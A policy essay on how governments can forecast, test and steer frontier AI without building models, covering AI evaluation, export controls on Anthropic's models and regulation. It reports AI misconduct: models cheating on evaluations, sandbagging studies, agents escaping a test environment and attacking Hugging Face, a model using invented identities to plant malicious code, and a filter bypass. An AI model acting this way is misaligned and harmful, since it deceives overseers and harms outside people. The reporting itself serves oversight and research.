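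The same proposal expected five gigafactories by 2027 and the French supercomputer Alice Recoque in 2026. Eight months later, the gigafactories had only reached the bidding stage. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) now gives 2027 for Alice Recoque. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the European Commission was reportedly considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years, but the public funding planned in the 2026 gigafactory call was a tenth of that.

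Extrapolating a trend can also produce an overestimate. Epoch AI found that additions to the world's AI computing power were growing about sixfold a year in 2023. Projecting that rate over the next three years would have given a figure about 14 times too high, because growth fell to 2.5-fold a year. Another forecast had open-weight models reaching parity on 3 December 2026, but a three-month lag remained. The lag estimates in the tables also extend present trends, so a change in any of those trends could make the estimates wrong by a year or more.

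### Carnegie's four scenarios

A government can also plan for several futures instead of relying on one forecast. Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, define four scenarios by the speed of frontier progress and the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. They call the scenarios Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World.

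Chokepoint World has fast progress and a large gap. More computing power keeps bringing large gains, companies prevent distillation and protect their methods, and the American government limits who can use the best systems. In the longer formula, *g* is high and *d* keeps growing. Open-weight models would no longer keep followers within a year of the frontier, and the British plan or a single gigafactory would leave its owner far behind. A pooled project would be most valuable in this world, where the United States would also have the most reason to stop it.

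If the gap stays small, adaptation is the better investment however fast the frontier moves, and the money a pooled project would have cost could go into using AI well. The Carnegie analysts point out that the size of the gap and the pace of progress aren't independent, since a race driven by computing power could bring both fast progress and a growing lead. They also think governments should prepare for more than one outcome, and that a strong position in the AI supply chain is valuable in almost all of them. This counts against Leicht's plan to risk that position on a single project.

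The evidence from 2026 fits fast progress with a small gap. The June restrictions showed how quickly a government could widen the gap in access while the gap in capability stayed the same. A country that relies on open-weight models could get early warning by tracking the lag on tests with private questions and the time between Chinese developers' major releases. If both lengthened for a year, the case for a pooled project would be much stronger, but at the pace of Europe's gigafactories, the project would need about two more years to open its first large site.

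## Testing frontier systems without building them

A government without a frontier model may still need to know what one can do, for example to decide how quickly to patch its networks. In independent evaluation, people outside the company test the model themselves. None of the five tasks involved strictly requires the evaluator to own a near-frontier model. The usual obstacle is access, which companies give British and American testers voluntarily and can withdraw.

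| Task | Access needed | Computing power | Staff | Possible without a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tests | An ordinary paid account | Very little | Subject experts, software engineers | Yes |
| Elicitation | Early access, filters off, high usage limits | A large bill for using the model | Engineers who build AI agents | Yes, if the developer cooperates |
| Inspecting weights and internal activity | The weights, or a desk at the developer | Dozens to hundreds of chips | Researchers who study models' inner workings | Yes for open-weight models, rarely for closed ones |
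| Checking training claims | Logs, data, unfinished versions of the model | Small training runs | People who have trained large models | Partly |
| Investigating incidents | Complete records, staff, the model involved | Heavy use of AI to read the records | Security investigators, agent specialists | Yes, with full records |

### Standard tests

In the simplest kind of evaluation, the tester sends the model a set of tasks through the same service that customers use, then scores the answers. The model runs on the developer's computers, so the tester needs hardly any chips. Good tasks are harder to get, because writing them takes people who know how a real network intrusion works or which step of a laboratory procedure beginners fail at. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023, argues that state testers have an advantage because they can draw on national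 security expertise that others lack.

The software is free. AISI has published much of its own, along with a playbook for organisations that want to build a similar institute.

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of testing a model through an ordinary account. The developer can watch what the tester does and revoke the account. Researchers often cannot confirm which version of a model they are testing, or whether it behaves the same way for the public. The EU's code of practice encourages developers to give outside evaluators free credits, sometimes worth $1,000 or more. At $10 per million tokens, $1,000 buys 100 million tokens, enough for a single attempt at one of AISI's longest tests.

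Scores can also mislead because models cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so evaluators have to read what the model did as well as count its successes.

People without even an account have to rely on what others publish. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* collects the public evidence to check Anthropic's claims about its Mythos models, but much of that evidence came from Anthropic itself or from testers it had given access.

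### Elicitation

A model's score depends on how much effort the tester puts in. Most tests of AI agents stop the agent after a fixed number of tokens to keep the cost down. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports what happened when the institute raised that limit. Agents solved about 8 per cent of AISI's shorter hacking tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more. No model with fewer than 30 million tokens completed the institute's simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

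The token limit also changes the headline result. AISI measures the length of tasks that models complete in 80 per cent of attempts, rather than half. By that standard, the best models manage tasks of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. An institute that could afford only the smaller budget would have reported a task length one-seventh as long. It would also have measured slower progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. The trend over the past year is about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget.

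Extra tokens don't help on every task. On a test of medical conversations, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack.

Testers also have to deal with the developer's filters, which block dangerous requests. Tests with the filters on measure the public product. To measure what the model could do for someone who got round the filters, testers need them switched off, which only the developer can do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute can have them switched off as a trusted testing partner.

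Some models might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 AISI published the results of a game that tested ten ways to detect it. One team secretly trained some models to underperform, and another team had to identify them. Questioning the models from outside didn't work, because the sandbaggers convincingly imitated weaker models. Briefly training them on correct answers restored their full ability. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

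That game is among the better evidence that deeper access changes what testers find. A tester with a normal account would have accepted the low scores, while one who could fine-tune the model would not have. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, but fine-tuning a closed one requires the developer's permission.

### Weights and internal activity

As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in these numbers, such as one that appears when someone has instructed the model to lie. A probe might then catch a lie that isn't apparent from the text. To use this technique, researchers need to run the model's weights on a machine where they can record these numbers.

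Governments can obtain the hardware needed for testing. Even Kimi K3 fits on a few dozen chips, and Britain's Isambard-AI has thousands. Researchers can learn testing methods on open models without having trained a large model.

Frontier firms don't normally hand over their weights, since a thief who copied them would have the whole model. Belfield expected in 2024 that outside testers would need structured access to models and perhaps the weights themselves. He also noted that no company then met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the one meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. An institute that kept copies from several companies would be a more attractive target than any one of them, so it would need better security than they had. Testers could avoid this problem by working on the developer's premises, but they would then be using the developer's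 machines on the developer's terms.

A cheaper option is to read the full reasoning that many models write out before they answer. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning before OpenAI released the model in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says this caught many cases of cheating and helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. Reading a model's reasoning requires no chips or access to its weights, but it depends on the model writing down what actually drives its answers, which nobody can guarantee for future models.

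### Training claims

Developers may claim that they removed weapons recipes from the training data, that the model never saw the test questions, or that a fault came from a particular stage of training. These claims matter for safety, but outsiders who see only the finished model can rarely check them. Open weights don't help much, because developers rarely release the training data with them.

In its GPT-5 evaluation, METR gave OpenAI a checklist of questions. The replies increased METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading, but they were still OpenAI's own claims. An inspector who had never trained a large model might not know which replies to doubt.

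Experience of training matters most for this task. Someone who has been through a large run knows what the logs normally contain, how often runs fail and which shortcuts tempt a tired team. But the run need not be at the frontier. In October 2026 AISI published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked and did little other damage, but a user might be able to undo it by fine-tuning. In 2025 the institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on how easily an attacker can plant poisoned documents in training data, and found that it may be easier than people had believed. Both studies were about training, and both used models far smaller than the leaders'. But small runs would miss any effects that appear only in the largest models.

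Belfield describes a physical way to check whether a company has trained a model it did not declare. An auditor would send coded challenges to random chips in a data centre, and a chip that replied too slowly might be busy on an undeclared run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but nothing about the work it was doing. The method needs legal authority over data centres and some clever engineering, but no AI model.

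### Incident inquiries

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the most detailed outside account so far of a failure inside a frontier firm. At 91 pages, it was more than twice as long as the report OpenAI published the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

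The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, four more than planned. They interviewed nine researchers and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of one of its models, worth about $400,000 at list prices, and raised its usual rate limits for them.

All the records came from OpenAI. The first batch covered about 285 agents that the company had found by searching for signs of the attack, a method that could have missed a great deal. After the investigators raised the limitations of their data, OpenAI provided a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had touched the main message board. To test this set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the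 agents in their records were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Outsiders who depend on a company's files can thus still check one set against another.

Other limits were harder to work around. The investigators could not query the main model involved, an internal one that OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own researchers. OpenAI could delete non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they mark it. The seven agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the company's remedies would work.

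The investigators also could not read everything, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no case of it lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. A strong model under the evaluator's control would have helped here. An open-weight model a few months behind the frontier could have repeated part of the analysis on the same premises, so the evaluator would not have needed a frontier model or one it had built itself.

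Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong mostly criticised OpenAI's terms. One wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the American transport safety board has after an air crash, required by law if the companies refuse. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week to realise its own models were responsible, so the company's own monitoring could not replace outside scrutiny.

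People without access to a company's systems can sometimes spot an incident. In August, two researchers searching the open web for stray AI agents found two months of activity on a public wiki. TNW stresses that their evidence linking it to OpenAI was circumstantial and rested partly on account names. The researchers could detect the odd activity, but they would have needed the company's records to explain it.

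Evaluators can cause incidents too. In late July AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times on several models, with internet access enabled and the filters turned off. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win the maintainer's approval. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of noticing and has found no real-world harm. It admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and it plans to have METR review the case.

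### Four government institutes

AISI is the best resourced of the government testers for which figures are public, with £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public supercomputers. Its chief technology officer came from OpenAI. According to its review of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 leading models by that December, some before release.

AISI's results have been informative, and not always welcome to the companies. In 2023 the best models could do beginner-level hacking tasks, and by 2025 AISI found they were starting to complete tasks that usually need ten years' experience. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of eight months the previous November. It then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded even the faster trend. A later version of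 Mythos became the first model to take over a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. In September AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

AISI has no legal right to any of this access. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* describes an exchange in the House of Commons over a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. If the report is right, one company's decision kept the world's best-known public tester from testing one of the strongest models. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers expertise to an industry-wide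 effort and says it is not seeking to impose requirements.

The American centre, CAISI, is much smaller. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million and considers that too little for the centre's duties. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it does the same work. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated those with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements, which are all voluntary, cover tests both before and after release, as Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* explains.

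CAISI's recent public assessments have mostly concerned Chinese open-weight models, whose weights it can download without the developers' permission. It publishes less about what it finds in American models. One exception is the pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 that the centre, then called US AISI, carried out with its British counterpart (US AISI, 2024). According to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI in August 2026 but did not publish it. CAISI also lacks a secure legal footing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* discusses a bill that would write the centre into law, making it harder for a hostile administration to abolish, and slightly increase its funding.

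Unlike the British and American bodies, the EU's AI Office has a legal right of access to models. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can require the developer to provide access, including to source code. Companies that refuse can be fined. The office had around 125 staff in 2025, but only one of its units dealt with the safety of these models, and the Commission has paid contractors to develop some of its tests. Unlike AISI, the office is not known for publishing evaluations. Its right of access is of little use without skilled staff, whom it has to recruit on EU pay scales.

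South Korea funds both national models and a test institute. Its AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, with plans for about 30 staff, inside ETRI, which later joined NC AI's team in the national model contest. ETRI has therefore housed both testers and model builders. This has not clearly given the country more insight into American or Chinese frontier systems, since it still needs their developers' cooperation for anything beyond normal access.

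Small institutes can share the work of testing. The Korean institute belongs to a network with members in ten places, including Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU. When the network met in Seoul in July 2026, it had just finished its first guidance on good practice (AISI, 2026). A year earlier, its members jointly tested whether AI agents leak sensitive information or assist fraud.

### What one thorough test costs

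Published figures are enough to estimate the cost of testing one model well, except that the price per token has to be assumed. An agent rereads most of its tokens at a discounted price, so $10 per million is a plausible average for a strong model. The attack simulations use AISI's scale for the leading models, which was ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The short tasks are the 78 in AISI's published comparison, with five attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

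| Item | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two attack simulations, ten attempts each | 2 billion | $20,000 |
| 78 short hacking tasks, five attempts each | 19.5 billion | $195,000 |
| The same again for software and AI research tasks | 19.5 billion | $195,000 |
| 20 specialists for a month | – | about $1.5 million |
| Total | 41 billion | about $1.9 million |

The staff cost is AISI's whole budget divided by 100 technical staff, or £660,000 a year each. That is more than salaries alone because it also covers managers, buildings and equipment. The token costs assume every attempt uses its full allowance, which many won't. METR's six days at OpenAI used model time worth about as much as all the tests in the table.

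A three-month training run using all of Amazon's New Carlisle site would cost about $2.2 billion, more than 1,000 times as much as the test. AISI's annual budget is about 4 per cent of the cost of that run. CAISI's annual budget would pay for eight such tests if it spent the money on nothing else. OpenAI and Anthropic together were recently releasing about seven new models a year, so that would be just enough to test the new models from those two companies.

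Testing costs will rise as tasks get longer. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow almost in proportion to the time a person would take, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. At two billion tokens, one attempt costs $20,000, so five attempts at each of 50 week-long tasks would cost $5 million. Falling token prices will offset some of this, and AISI has released software that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough. But there is no obvious point at which a tester can stop spending. Willison (2026) reports Drew Breunig's observation that Mythos kept achieving more in AISI's tests as more was spent.

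Companies often give testers free tokens. This covers the expense but makes testers more dependent on the companies, because a company that dislikes their questions can reduce their allowance. An institute with AISI's budget can pay for its own tokens, but most members of the network probably can't.

### Whether evaluators need to train models

Some researchers think a country that stops training large models will lose the ability to judge them, and they can point to universities as a precedent. Nur Ahmed and two colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. Academics who had once built the leading systems ended up studying companies' systems through accounts that the companies could change or close.

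Universities have since regained some of this ground. Open-weight models let them fine-tune and inspect systems only months behind the frontier. Governments also pay for outside work. By February 2026, an AISI-led programme had raised £27 million for alignment research and chosen its first 60 projects. But universities have been slower to regain the knowledge they lost about how the strongest models are made.

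Critics also worry, correctly, that outsiders miss unreleased systems. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally before outsiders heard of it, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was one that OpenAI never meant to sell. In October 2026 AISI itself wrote that risks were emerging earlier, during development. Tests shortly before release come too late for these risks. A publicly funded model would not help, because even if Britain had trained one as good as GPT-5, its testers would have known no more about what was running inside OpenAI. They would have needed a right to be told about internal models and to test them.

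Others think public bodies can test frontier models well without building them if they have access to the models, good pay for staff and borrowed computing power. AISI is their best example. It has never trained a frontier model, yet it noticed that common token limits hid much of what models could do, and its staff include people who built such models elsewhere. Incidents in July 2026 also suggest that building models doesn't guarantee handling them well. OpenAI and AISI both lost control of agents during hacking tests that month, and OpenAI, which has far more experience training models, had the more serious incident.

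That comparison proves little on its own, because OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and AISI ran a few at a time. Nobody seems to have tried the obvious experiment of giving the same model to two teams, one with experience training models and one without, and comparing what they find.

The skills of people who leave frontier firms go out of date. Someone who left in 2023 has never seen a reasoning model trained at full scale. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, says that how fast the technology moves compared with governments keeps her up at night. Higher pay would maintain a steady flow of recruits who recently left frontier firms. Companies could also lend engineers, as SEMATECH's members did, although an engineer on loan may be reluctant to embarrass their employer.

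The remaining way for inspectors to stay in practice is to train a modest model. A run the size of Apertus would occupy Isambard-AI for up to ten weeks, but they could learn many of the same lessons in a week from one a tenth as large. The model would be years behind the frontier, which hardly matters because the aim is to have a few dozen inspectors who have watched a run fail and know which logs to ask for.

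## What governments can steer without a frontier model

Inspectors can tell a government what a company's model does. To change what the company builds, releases or sells, the government also needs leverage, such as a law the company must obey, a contract it wants or a part it can't do without. Governments have used all three on technology companies in recent years without owning a frontier model. The United States has the most leverage, as Anthropic and OpenAI found in June 2026.

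### Laws and courts

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, partly because ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and reopened it four weeks later with an age check, clearer privacy notices and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. OpenAI probably complied because other European regulators enforce the same law and could have issued similar orders. The order changed how OpenAI offered ChatGPT but not what the model could do.

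Newer laws deal with safety directly. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. A California law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), about a million times the maximum fine per violation, so California's law must work mainly through publicity.

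Courts enforce these duties, but slowly, and companies can also go to court to challenge them, as Google has done with the Commission's order to share search data. A law also applies only to what a company does in that government's market, so a developer that dislikes a rule can release its model there late or not at all.

### How Washington cut off Fable and Mythos

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for testing powerful models. Developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and officials help choose those partners, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026),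 a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order does not authorise any compulsory licence for releasing a model, but that limit applies only to its section on testing. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strict filters and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains.

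The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had bypassed Fable's filters. The researchers prompted the model to find software flaws, and in one case it wrote code to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused.

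Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, foreigners could still get the ability that worried the government from a company Washington does not control.

The legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence and takes effect immediately. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Rozenshtein calls the Anthropic order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

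American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who sends a prompt to Fable receives only an answer, not the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce had classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The regulation cited in the letter also concerned military intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia and China, whereas the order covered all foreigners. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members doubted the existing law went that far.

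A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, when Fable had already been offline for 11 days. An order that takes effect within hours can achieve its aim before a judge reviews it, even if its legality is doubtful.

American users got access back first. According to Bove, on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies while the company was still negotiating over its foreign partners. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

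Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that in exchange for the Commerce Department lifting the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access, staff and computing power. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. In 18 days, the government had changed a product already on sale and gained a larger role in testing future models.

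OpenAI faced the same pressure without a formal order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* that the group had about 20 partners, each of whom the government had approved by name.

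News came on 7 July that OpenAI could go ahead, after more testing by the American test centre CAISI, and the public launch followed on 9 July. A White House official disputed that the government had cleared the release, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release. But Lutnick had reportedly phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn against a public release without prior approval, according to Techopedia. Both accounts can be true, because the request was legally voluntary but came just after OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic.

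Foreign governments could only protest. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British customers still lost access to the model.

The cut-off also hurt the United States, because American customers lost Fable for as long as foreign ones did. Rozenshtein notes that the order could have barred some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and that a long ban might have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. Each use of this power gives foreign buyers a reason to look for other suppliers, and it doesn't stop people from using open-weight models they have already downloaded.

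### Purchasing, public land and shares

Governments also steer as customers. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not allow its models to be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic still relied heavily on federal contracts, according to Bove, yet it kept its restrictions and went to court. Investors valued the company at nearly a trillion dollars after the dispute began, so losing one very large customer evidently did not cripple it. Federal agencies were also among the users who regained access to Mythos in June, which suggests that the government needed the product too. If the Pentagon could not use its spending to change Anthropic's rules, a small country's education ministry has little hope of doing so. The ministry can still get better terms on price, data storage and notice of changes, especially if it buys together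 with others.

Governments can ask for something in return when companies build on public land or need public money or power. In January 2025 President Joe Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for large AI data centres. Among other conditions, the order would have required developers to assess the national security implications of the models they built there. Donald Trump revoked it six months later. Even a lasting condition would bind only the companies that took the deal, and a developer with enough private land can refuse it. A government offering one site among many has little leverage to demand changes to the model, although it could reasonably ask for a share of the computing time.

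Shares give a government influence only if they carry the right powers. In August 2025 the American government took about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Two months earlier it had received a single "golden share" in US Steel that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as closing plants. That stake is far smaller but gives the government much more control. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund had invested in Anthropic, but Singaporean users still lost access to Fable along with everyone else.

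Most governments also couldn't afford a large stake. Ten per cent of Anthropic would have cost about $97 billion in May 2026. All £1.1 billion in the British AI plan would have bought around 0.15 per cent.

### Control of a needed part

A country that makes something the AI industry can't replace can influence companies elsewhere. The Dutch firm ASML is the only company that makes the machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips, and since 2019 the Dutch government has barred it from selling them to China. This has made it much harder for Chinese firms to produce their own AI chips. However, the Dutch acted under American pressure, and the machines contain American parts, so the Netherlands shares this power with the United States.

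China used its own leverage in October 2025, when it announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals used in chip-making equipment and many other products. Within weeks, Washington suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and Beijing suspended the new controls in turn.

These measures are much better at stopping AI development than at shaping it. Withholding a machine or a metal can slow a developer down, but it can't make the developer test a model more carefully unless someone negotiates that as a condition of supply. Each threat to withhold supply also encourages customers to find another source. The United States' November 2026 rule on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies has the same problem, since it gives those companies another reason to help build a Chinese chip industry.

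### What a public model would add

A state without its own model can therefore still change what companies do, though some states can do far more than others. Supporters of public AI want governments to have a model as well. In 2024 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy group at Vanderbilt University, made a national security case for the US government to own and run cloud infrastructure, data and models, and to regulate private AI much like a public utility. For example, a cloud company might have to serve all customers on equal terms, and the law might stop chip makers, cloud companies and model developers from owning one another.

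The Vanderbilt group argued that a contractor might withhold a critical service because its leaders disagreed with the government. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who published a critique of the group's paper, asked when a major technology company had ever done so. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is now a partial example, because the company refused particular uses while still offering the service. The Pentagon could turn to other American suppliers, but a foreign ministry would need a fallback much more if it lost access to all the leading American models at once.

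As long as companies keep releasing open-weight models, a government can use one as its fallback instead of training its own. It is more useful to invest in computers, people to run them and regular practice at switching to the fallback.

A government's bargaining power with a frontier firm depends on its alternatives. Suppose, with invented figures, that a frontier service is worth £100 million a year to a government, and that a public model would be worth £70 million and cost £20 million to run. The public model's net benefit is £50 million, so the government should pay no more than £50 million for the frontier service, because above that price its own model is the better deal. But if an open-weight model is worth £65 million and costs the same to run, the most the government should pay is £55 million even without a public model. The public model therefore saves at most £5 million a year,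 before the cost of training it, and saves nothing if it is worse than the open-weight model.

The Vanderbilt group also expected private contractors to offer lower prices and deliver on time if they knew the government could do the work itself. Lockwood replied that supercomputer projects run late because they are the first of their kind, and he asked for an example of public competition fixing this. He thought the group was confusing two aims with very different costs and risks: replacing things that anyone can buy and competing with industry on new technology.

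A public developer could also set a standard for others. It can publish what it costs to train and run a model, which private firms rarely do, and it can document its training data in detail, as the Swiss Apertus team has done. It would be less able to set a standard for safety at the frontier. Anthropic and its partners spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, but a public team whose model could not find serious software flaws would have no reason to build such safeguards. It therefore could not show what good ones cost or embarrass a company whose safeguards were weak.

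In-house expertise is the better argument. The Vanderbilt group wanted public staff who could judge contractors' proposals and study dangerous abilities early. Lockwood doubted that the government could hire them cheaply. He also thought that building frontier models to inspect would mean competing directly with the largest AI companies, which he considered hopeless, and he preferred partnership. Both have a point, since officials need expertise to manage a partner but can get much of it by training small models. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years before June 2026, but it offered them much more after Commerce shut down its best product, which suggests that partnership works better when the government can also compel companies.

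Money spent on a public model could be spent on other things. The £1.1 billion in Britain's plan would fund its AI Security Institute for nearly 17 years. Cancelling a computing project would not automatically send the money to inspectors, though, because the two have different budgets and supporters. Skilled staff are harder to divide between the two, because the people who can run a large training project are often the ones who could examine a company's training logs.

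Some critics also fear that public models would speed up the race between developers. Japan's Fifth Generation project did so in the 1980s, prompting Britain and the United States to start programmes of their own. A model two years behind the frontier would do little to hurry Anthropic or OpenAI. A well-funded pooled project within months of the frontier might, and its members' rivals would probably respond. The public models that give governments the most leverage are therefore also the most likely to speed up the race. A public model that lags by a year or more adds little to either leverage or the race, and its value lies in the staff it trains and the particular users it serves.

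### Drug regulation as a comparison

Medicines are the usual example of a state judging products it does not make. A company tests a drug on animals and then on increasingly large groups of people, under plans the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has seen in advance. FDA scientists then check the data and inspect the factories, and the company cannot sell the drug until it persuades the agency that the drug is safe and works. In the early 1960s, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up approval of the sedative thalidomide because she found the safety evidence inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. Kelsey could judge the drug without being able to manufacture it because she had medical training, access to the company's data and the power to refuse approval.

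The comparison with drug regulation supports spending on inspectors and legal powers before spending on government-built models. Drug companies pay fees that cover much of the cost of FDA review, and AI companies could fund reviews of their models the same way. Anthropic has said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, similar to the FDA's.

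A drug, though, is a fixed substance for stated conditions, while a model has no fixed list of uses and its developer can change its behaviour at any time, as Anthropic did with Fable's new filter. FDA reviewers can compare patients who took a drug with those who did not, but AI testers have no agreed way to say how serious a failure is. After the June dispute, Anthropic proposed scoring each way of bypassing a model's safeguards on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. If Amazon, Commerce and Anthropic had shared such a scale in June, they might at least have agreed on what was in dispute.

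Drugs and AI models also differ in how long their release can be delayed for approval. A standard FDA review takes about ten months. A model held back that long would come out behind newer open-weight models, which is one reason developers argued over periods of 14, 30 or 90 days. A drug in a company's laboratory endangers few people outside it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment. Approval before sale would come too late to prevent that kind of accident.

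### The United States, China and everyone else

| Lever | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | Can bind the leading firms directly | Can bind its own firms directly | Can set conditions for selling in their market |
| Access to models | Can cut off foreign users of American services | Can restrict new releases, but not copies already downloaded | Can only block models at home |
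| Public purchasing | Large, though Anthropic resisted it | Large for domestic firms | Small unless countries buy together |
| Land, power and money | Useful to firms short of sites | Useful to firms short of chips | Mostly limited to one site or project |
| Shares | Affordable, but influence depends on voting rights | State fund holds stakes in DeepSeek and Moonshot | Minority stakes at most |
| Supply chain | Chip design and software | Rare earths | Dutch machines, Taiwanese chip plants, South Korean memory |

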